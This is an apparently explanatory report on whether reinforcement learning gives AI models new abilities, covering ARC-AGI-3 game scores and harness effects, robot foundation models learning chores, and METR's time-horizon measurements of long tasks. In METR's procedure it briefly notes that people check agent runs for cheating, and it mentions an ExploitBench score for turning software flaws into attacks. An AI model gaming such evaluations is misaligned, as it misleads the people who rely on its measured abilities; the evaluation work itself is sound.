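Reinforcement can create skills in principle. AdA started from random weights, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. Yue and colleagues think language models differ because they have far more possible actions at each step, so they must rely on pretraining to produce anything sensible enough to reward. In their view, this reliance also keeps the models close to the kinds of answer familiar from pretraining.

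ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argued that earlier reinforcement training runs had been too short. Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The starting model had already been trained on a stronger model's solutions, so the experiment tested the effect of adding reinforcement to both pretraining and imitation.

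*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) accepts that ordinary reinforcement learning makes no progress on problems a model never solves, but argues that a curriculum, a deliberate ordering of training problems, can overcome this. Practice on somewhat easier problems could raise the model's success rate on a hard problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, which is high enough for ordinary sampling to start finding solutions.

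The disagreement is partly about what counts as "beyond the base model". A language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of tries even random text would contain a correct solution. The phrase therefore has to mean beyond what the base model can do in a stated number of tries. This distinction matters less for first attempts, because raising a success rate from one in 10,000 to 90% makes a useless model useful, whether or not the solution was already within the base model's reach.

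Yue and colleagues' results also come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, answering in a single turn. They left open whether much more reinforcement would eventually change the result, and suggested that agents might discover more because they can act and see what happens. Developers have since used far more reinforcement and trained models much more as agents, so the finding may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

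### Base models and reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 as a test meant to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that larger models and more pretraining data made little difference on these puzzles. As of March 2026, even the newest base models, which answer without extended reasoning, still did poorly. The breakthrough came with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. This seems to be evidence against the idea that pretraining is enough.

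The foundation credits reasoning at test time, not reinforcement specifically. The two are hard to separate, because developers used large-scale reinforcement to teach models such as o1 to reason this way. Yue and colleagues found that base models' rare correct answers to hard competition problems also tended to contain long reasoning, in which the model caught its own mistakes. Reinforcement may therefore have made this occasional behaviour routine. ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are easy to mark, so giving a base model 1,000 tries at each one would help to show whether this explains the contrast.

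Practice on similar puzzles may also be part of the explanation. In one written solution, Gemini 3 correctly used the numbers that ARC data files assign to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included plenty of ARC data. It also described how a developer could automatically generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, so that the test would measure practice rather than adaptation.

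The foundation concluded from this that reasoning models do well only where they have enough background knowledge and where their answers could be checked exactly during training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, which makes that conclusion harder to maintain unless OpenAI had trained the model on similar games.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

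For robots, the first try matters more than pass@k, because a robot can't pick up a glass 256 times and keep only the best result. Robot foundation models usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, then learn to predict the movements people make when operating robots by remote control. Like language model pretraining, this training uses prediction without rewards.

In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested such training by putting wheeled, two-armed robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. Each robot received a simple instruction, such as to put the dishes in the sink, and had to work out the steps itself. The tasks often took two to five minutes. The model succeeded consistently at several of them in every home, without reinforcement learning.

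To find out what made this possible, the company trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of distinct examples. Performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Both versions did much worse without the wider training data, which included data from other kinds of robots and images from the web.

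This is good evidence for breadth, though only the rooms and objects were new. The training data already included many examples of putting dishes in different sinks.

### What practice adds for a robot

Amin and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, measured the effect of reinforcement on the task itself. Their method has four steps:

1. The robot model learns the task from human demonstrations.
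2. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
3. A second network learns to predict how long the robot will take to succeed from any given moment. An action counts as good if things go sufficiently better than predicted afterwards.
4. The robot model trains on everything, including the failures, with a label on each action for whether it was good. When the robot goes back to work, its instructions include the "good" label, so it favours the better actions.

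The reward falls as time passes and includes a large penalty for failure, so the robot learns to be quick as well as reliable.

After the robot had learned from demonstrations, practicing the same tasks more than doubled its successes per hour on two of the hardest, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. It then succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

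The improvement took many attempts. For cardboard boxes, each round of practice consisted of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and reached double the starting rate only after the second. In another test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt from a starting position that often led it to leave the collar facing down. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

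Broad training was therefore enough for a robot to complete a familiar chore in an unfamiliar kitchen, while speed and high reliability came from practising the particular job. A café owner can tolerate a few hundred bad espressos during practice, but other first attempts have to be made without this kind of practice.

### A general model that learned from specialists

In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), Physical Intelligence's next model succeeded about as often as those reinforcement-trained specialists on espresso, box and laundry tasks, without extra training for any single task. It also completed more boxes and varied laundry per hour.

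However, the general model's training data included recordings of the specialists' practice, so it had learned to imitate skills that other models gained through reinforcement, much as the small Qwen model learned from DeepSeek-R1. When Ai and colleagues removed all recordings of robots working on their own, the model did worse on every task in the comparison, particularly in speed. Those recordings also included many runs by models trained without reinforcement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the specialists' contribution.

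The same model did surprisingly well on some things it had apparently never practised. Physical Intelligence had collected shirt-folding data mostly on small, light arms and none on a larger pair of industrial arms. On the larger arms, the model folded shirts successfully 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who had also never folded shirts with those arms. The model also adapted its movements. People using the small arms often tilted the gripper to pick up cloth, but on the larger arms the model brought the gripper straight down, which suited those arms better.

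It could also spin a desk fan or scoop rice into a cooker, although nobody had collected robot data for either task. It could not complete longer new tasks on its own. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it needed a person to talk it through the steps. Ai and colleagues then used records of this coaching to train a separate planner, which gave the instructions about as well as the person had.

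Varied experience again mattered more than volume. Removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks clearly hurt performance on new short tasks, while removing a random 20% hurt it much less. The model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, so most of its competence carried over, but its failure rate at least doubled.

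### Other robot results from 2026

Generalist, another robotics company, announced in April that its GEN-1 model averaged 99% on simple tasks, compared with 64% for earlier models. GEN-1 used an hour of robot data for each result, so these were not first attempts.

Its successor needed much less. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model averaged a 59% success rate on ten simple tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar, after a single 3-to-12-second demonstration and with no change to its weights. Ten small weight updates, using five minutes of data per task, raised this to 83% and so removed more than half of the failures.

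The ability to learn from one demonstration came from pretraining on recordings of physical work. gmagazine reports that Generalist used no meta-learning to produce it. According to IoT Tech News, one of the company's explanations is that physical work is repetitive, so the model may have learned to spot a cycle and continue it. The demonstration probably adds little skill. In Li (2026), *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, Generalist compares it to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. The model can still improvise. After researchers showed it how to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, they replaced the brush with a banana, and the model swept with the banana.

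General-purpose language models have begun to control robots too. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlling a two-armed robot had 30 tries at each of 16 tasks (*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier tries.

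The improvement between the two versions would be some of the best evidence that skills carry over to a very different kind of task if OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra mainly on text, code and images, but it would fit the sceptics' view equally well if the company added a lot of robot data. Performance also depends heavily on how a model controls the robot. In tests by Anthropic, language models that directed an arm through low-level commands completed at most 5.5% of full tasks, and they did better when they could use pretrained robot models to make the movements.

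In *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), Dream Labs advertises a model that can run an unfamiliar two-armed robot without demonstrations or further training. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, lets customers train its models further on their own data, which makes sense if practice on the customer's own task still improves performance.

### An experiment that could settle the point

A decisive experiment would start with one pretrained model whose training data is entirely public. Researchers would choose several families of tasks, such as planning puzzles, spreadsheet repairs and board games with invented rules, and remove anything similar to some of them from the data. They would then compare three versions of the model on the families they had held back:

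- a version with no reinforcement, taught only to give answers in the right format;
- a version with reinforcement on all the other families;
- a version with reinforcement on the held-back families as well.

Each version would have the same harness and the same time to reason, and the researchers would record success on the first try and within 1,000 tries. If the version without reinforcement eventually solved nearly everything the others could, most of the skills would have come from pretraining, even if reinforcement made them reliable. If practice on other families let a model solve tasks that the version without reinforcement never solved, reinforcement would have created a general ability. The sceptics would be right if only practice on the held-back families made much difference.

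Companies can't easily run this experiment on their existing models, but they can test them on material newer than the training data. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, might partly reflect exposure to old flaws. It built a new version of the test from flaws dating from June to August 2026, and the model scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, the original score greatly overstated the model's success rate on new flaws.

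Access to the training data doesn't always show whether a task is new, either. Ai and colleagues had all of their robot's training data but couldn't say for certain which tasks were new to it, because the recordings contained so many scenes and movements that might have taught it something related. It would be easier to choose the test tasks before collecting any data and exclude them from the recordings.

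## Whether models can work out an unfamiliar environment in one sitting

When the rules of a task are new, a model can't rely on knowledge alone and has to experiment to find them. Its weights don't change while it works, so anything it learns has to stay in its input or its notes. DeepMind's AdA could do this in worlds like the billions it had trained on. The three views differ on whether a general-purpose model can do it too, and whether it would need similar practice first.

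The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. Models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, and one scored 99.9% in September. These games fall under "new rules", one of the four degrees of novelty.

### A game with no instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a four-character code instead of a title, because a title might contain a hint. One game in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, cd82, is about paint. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, with a container on it and a pattern in the top left corner. Players of these games have at most five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains what the controls do or how to win.

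The player starts pressing keys and finds that one rotates the container and another makes it dip or pour paint. Where the paint goes depends on which way the container is facing. The player can now infer that the pattern in the corner is the target. The player has to turn the container the right way before pouring, and the level ends when the result matches the pattern. Then a harder level begins, and the player has to guess which lessons still apply.

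The first level of each game is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, while later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far. Nothing changes between moves, so the player doesn't need quick reactions.

The foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that its designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

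### The scoring rule

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and the score follows from that idea. It compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people who are also playing for the first time. If $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the agent's number of actions, the agent's score for the level is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

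An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that finishes it in 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. To save money, the foundation stops an agent in official tests once it has used about five times as many actions as people needed, so a finished level rarely scores below about 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent finishes $k$, the score is

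$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The second term is the weighted average of the level scores. The overall result is the average over all games.

In a six-level game, an agent that completes the first three levels in as many actions as people took and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. An agent that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as people did scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean either that an agent never understood the game or that it understood the game but used more actions than people did.

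### Where the human baseline comes from

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. They got one attempt per game but could restart the current level. In a 90-minute session, a person attempted about nine games and earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game solved. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. The foundation considered a game for the collection only if at least two of the ten people finished every level.

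The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken, counting only the people who finished it. If an even number of people finished, the baseline is the higher of the two middle values.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the human score at 100%, in the sense that some people solved every game, but a typical person did much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, since it was defending its own model's score, but the average was bound to fall well below 100% because some people got stuck and the scoring formula squares any inefficiency.

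### Scores from March to December

The foundation divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaking them. It keeps the remaining 55 fully private for a contest. The hidden games have mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so a score on one set is a poor guide to the score on another.

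The harness matters as much as the set. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The foundation also has a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own system for storing a model's reasoning and condensing long histories.

| 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
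| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| By August | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 100% |
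| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |

Published figures for the launch differ slightly, but all are close to zero, so the differences are unimportant. The announcement gave a single figure of 0.26% for "frontier AI". The technical paper, as revised in April, lists four models with scores from 0.1% to 0.5%, which average 0.3%. Other accounts give 0.51%, probably the top score with less rounding.

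The Decoder reported 30.2% for Opus 5 and compared it with 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is probably unfair to Opus 5, because its score seems to come from the harder semi-private games, while OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the easier public ones. According to the same article, 30.2% is four times the previous record, which is consistent with the official score of 7.8% on the semi-private games.

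GPT-6 Astra is the first model whose result clearly answers the main question. ARC Prize found that it took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, so it didn't succeed by trying everything. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6 Astra's successor was the first to reach 100%. Other developers have come close. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with a provider adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness.

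Faisal also reports the foundation's annual contest results, published on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. A year earlier, the lab had won a preview contest on three hidden games with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions changed the screen and mostly searched by trial and error.

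### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 records of their play on the public games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution to each game, and people checked the findings. Three kinds of failure were common, and later models had to overcome them.

Models often identified what an action did without working out why it mattered. In cd82, Opus had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth action and had observed the paint pour by its sixth. It never combined these observations into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored zero.

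They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation or a colour-filling puzzle, and one of the models took another game for Breakout. The reviewers found similar confusion with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and several others. Sceptics would expect this from a model that relies on resemblance to its training data.

Finally, a model could finish a level and learn the wrong lesson from it. In ka59, the player controls two characters and has to get them to two outlined targets. Opus wrongly believed that clicking teleported the active character, but it solved the first level in 37 actions anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus went on clicking the targets and never recovered.

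Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 proposed more possibilities, often including the right one, but didn't settle on any of them. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, Opus gave one explanation too much probability on too little evidence, while GPT-5.5 kept spreading its probability over too many.

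The evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct because its official runs didn't include its reasoning. The reviewers instead used a separate run in which they asked it to describe its thinking. Some of what looked like indecision may also have been forgetting.

### Remembering what happened

OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and suspected that forgetting was a cause. OpenAI's models reason privately before each action, but the standard harness deleted that reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and a few brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

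OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced the deletion of old moves with compaction, in which the system summarises a long record and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. In a game OpenAI gave as an example, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

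The same two settings are in OpenAI's ordinary products and contain no advice about the games. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate of the average human tester's score, so better memory alone didn't make it good at learning new rules.

### Writing the rules down as a program

Memory preserves a mistaken theory as well as a correct one, so an agent also needs a way to test its theories. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, did this with a harness called Schema. The agent works roughly as follows:

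1. It decides which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change them.
3. It checks those predictions against what has already happened in the game, and revises the program where they fail.
4. It uses the program to plan its next moves.

If Opus had played ka59 this way, a program based on teleporting should have made a wrong prediction as soon as the second level began to go badly. The method also suits the scoring rule, which doesn't count actions taken inside the agent's own program.

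Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6. These scores overstate first-attempt performance because when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

Writing programs doesn't guarantee a high score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, teams report their own results on the public games. One system there, which keeps its rules in Python files, scored 19.8%. Another, in which one agent plays while a second rewrites and tests a working copy of the game, scored 78.4%. The second run cost about nine times as much, so the difference in scores may not be due to method alone.

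An explicit program is not necessary either. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO, running Claude Opus 5, finished all 183 public levels with a score of 100%. AVO was first built to write very fast code for graphics chips. It has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, but NVIDIA chose not to add a special layer for modelling the games. NVIDIA compares this result with a 30% baseline for Opus 5 and credits the system's design for the gain. That baseline appears to be the official semi-private score, in which case part of the gain comes from the public games being easier.

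Smaller models did well with simple tools. In June, Tufa Labs won an interim prize in the contest by letting an open model with 27 billion parameters write and run Python as it played. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-built tools lowered the score and that letting the model improvise worked better.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later contest entry whose agents tested their guesses a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, ruled-out guesses and reusable scripts. Listing ruled-out guesses directly addresses GPT-5.5's habit of returning to Tetris. The entry scored 75.56% on the leaderboard shown during the contest, running offline on a single graphics processor for nine hours. Frieder attributes the result to many small design and training choices rather than any single component.

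GPT-6 Astra needed less help. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of the moving parts in a single line. Schema makes a model do something similar, but the standard harness contains no instruction to do so. A short note is also easier to carry from move to move than a long description, which must help when the harness keeps only notes.

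### Whether the model or the harness deserves the credit

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that the same GPT-6 Astra weights scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the provider adapter. The best evidence that the harness made the difference is that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at the highest setting. On games that both harnesses solved, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

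There should be little private reasoning to preserve at the "none" setting, so much of the adapter's benefit there probably comes from a better record of the game itself.

However, the harness can't explain the improvement from one model to the next. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With better memory, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% even on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. The two memory systems may differ in detail, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Constantin rightly objects to news reports that compared 99.9% with 7.8%, since that comparison changes both the model and the harness.

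The foundation avoided special harnesses at first because of a test it ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three public games, then tried them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. However, the researchers hadn't seen either game, so the harness did help with an unfamiliar game, though unreliably.

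The foundation has since softened its position. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the settings and costs are reported. The foundation now publishes both scores. Alexis Fox, one of the researchers behind the Duke harness, and co-authors won first place in the contest's paper track for a system that stores a complete record of play and lets the model search it with code.

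The two scores are useful for different purposes. The adapter score is more relevant to how a deployed system would handle unfamiliar software, because that system would have its memory. People would also do badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move. The standard score measures how well a model manages with only its own notes, and Claude Fable 5.2 is better at this than GPT-6.2 Astra.

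### Whether the models had practised similar games

The games were hidden, but developers could learn the type of game from public examples. The foundation released three in July 2025 and 25 in March 2026, and people and agents have since played more than a million games. Developers could therefore have spent months generating thousands of imitations and training on them, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier ARC puzzles.

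OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which leaves the possibility open. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the robustness of that ability the key question and complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

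The contest can't settle this either. The games are hidden, so it is very unlikely that any entrant had seen the test, but they all knew the format and built their systems for it. One of the entries that Frieder selected for the ARC-AGI-3 track used weights trained with reinforcement learning on recordings of agents at work, though not on the test games. It switched to those weights only after six hours.

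The result would still have value if GPT-6 Astra had practised on imitations, because it had to discover the hidden games' rules and did so in fewer actions than most people. Such practice would mean that the model had learned to explore much as AdA did, by training on many related worlds. That would support the view that models must be trained to adapt, but it wouldn't show how well the model copes with an environment that isn't a small grid of coloured cells.

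OpenAI's article adds a little evidence by showing GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game has a well-known predecessor and its rules are printed on the cards, so it tests planning in a new setting more than the discovery of hidden rules.

Results from two older collections of games are consistent with the early ARC-AGI-3 scores. *BALROG* (2024) includes six games, from simple grid worlds to the notoriously difficult dungeon game NetHack. Models at the time could play some of the easy games but made almost no progress in NetHack. In *TALES* (2025), a collection of text adventures, the best agents did well on artificial games but scored under 15% on those written for people to enjoy. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. The games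 are also less suitable for measuring adaptation, since advice on NetHack and walkthroughs of classic adventures such as Zork are common online.

### What the games leave out

A mistake in ARC-AGI-3 wastes a few actions. Many games have an undo key, and a player who ruins a level can restart it. The best strategy is often to press an unknown key and see what happens, which would be dangerous when learning to operate a crane. Counting actions discourages aimless experiments, but the score counts both harmless wasted moves and moves that ruin a level simply as lost actions.

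The rules are also simple and fixed. ARC Prize notes that each game is deterministic and has a definite goal. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so an agent can establish a rule with one careful test. In a hospital or a market, an action may work nine times and fail the tenth, or work until somebody else changes their behaviour, so an agent needs many more observations. Nobody in these games misleads the agent or objects to what it does, either.

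The game also waits for each move, and how much the model thinks doesn't affect its score. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. People usually needed less than ten minutes, for about $15 to $20 each.

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, may not cover any of this. Faisal reports that it will focus on inventing new ideas and that the foundation hopes to launch it in early 2027.

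### A test that would close the gap

A better test would use environments created after a model's weights are fixed. Half could keep the format of ARC-AGI-3. The rest would look and work differently and have controls that nobody had published before. They could be control panels, simulated laboratories or office software, for example. If a model did well only on the ARC-AGI-3 format, the likely reason would be practice on similar games.

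Some of the environments should have chance effects, and in some the rules should change partway through without warning, as in Singh and colleagues' altered computer tasks. A few should contain actions that permanently end the attempt. These would need clues, such as a gauge that rises before a tank bursts, because even a skilled agent can't avoid a danger it has no way to detect. The agent would get one attempt, with no undo key and no restarts.

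First-time human players would face the same conditions. Every model would run with a plain harness and with its developer's usual memory settings. The researchers would report what share of environments each model and person completed, how many actions they used, and how often they ended an attempt with an action the clues should have warned them against.

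## How often a first attempt at a long task succeeds

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. If it also notices four out of five of its mistakes and redoes those steps once, that rises to 79%. Success on long tasks therefore depends on how often agents make mistakes and how many they catch, and a model's score on short questions is weak evidence of either.

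### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers proposed rating a model by the length of task it can complete, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

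1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. It puts the model in a harness, fixes any problems on a small set of practice tasks, and moves to a separate test set.
3. The agent makes six independent runs at each test task, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. People then look for cheating and broken tasks.
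4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

Each run starts afresh, with no memory of the others, so all six are first attempts.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. A March research note from METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

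$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The horizon measures only how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the time an agent can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### From 50% to 99%

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is several generations old but makes a convenient example. METR first put its 50% horizon at 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two numbers determine the curve, since 25/137 must equal $(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which makes $1/\beta$ about 1.23. At 99%, the formula then gives

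$$137\times\left(\tfrac{1}{99}\right)^{1.23}\approx 0.5\ \text{minutes}.$$

A model that could do a two-hour task about half the time could succeed almost every time only on half-minute tasks, if the curve relating success rate to task length holds that far.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of work, however much it has already done. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

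$$p(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

A model would succeed a quarter of the time on a task twice as long as its horizon, and an eighth of the time on one three times as long. Both curves below start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes.

| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | half a minute | 2 minutes |

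Ord's model predicts higher success rates for GPT-5 than METR's curve does on short tasks, and lower rates on long ones. For a task of about nine hours, it predicts a 6% success rate, compared with 24% on METR's curve.

Ord's model includes a possible reason for failure, which is that long tasks contain more steps and any of them can go wrong. METR's logistic curve doesn't include one, and *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles, treats the curve as a convenient summary rather than an account of how reasoning breaks down. The data don't show which shape is better. In a research note, METR tried a Weibull curve, a more flexible version of Ord's idea in which the failure rate can rise or fall as the task goes on. It predicted results on task families left out of the fit about as well as most of the logistic curves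 did.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. To show the effect, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

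This sensitivity is part of why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would also require many more tasks, most of them very short, and reliable human times for those are hard to get. At a true success rate of 99%, an agent would fail only about two tasks in a suite of 228, so one broken task or wrongly marked answer would change the estimate a lot. METR reasonably expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% ones, but that doesn't show how short they are now.

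### Whether a failed attempt is bad luck

An agent with a 50% success rate could have an even chance on every task, or it could always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of these tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

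Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on each of the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%, the same as if it had an even chance on every task, but retrying helps much less. Most of its failures are on tasks it always fails, so after one failure a second attempt succeeds only one time in six. With unlimited retries, it would solve about two thirds of the tasks, whereas an agent with an even chance on every task would approach 100%. After one success, a second attempt at the same task succeeds five times in six.

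(Six runs aren't enough to prove that a task is safe. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes six runs out of six slightly more often than not.)

Other models show the same pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reanalyses METR's public data on 26 models. If runs were independent and the probability of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. A task's difficulty for a particular model clearly depends on much besides its length.

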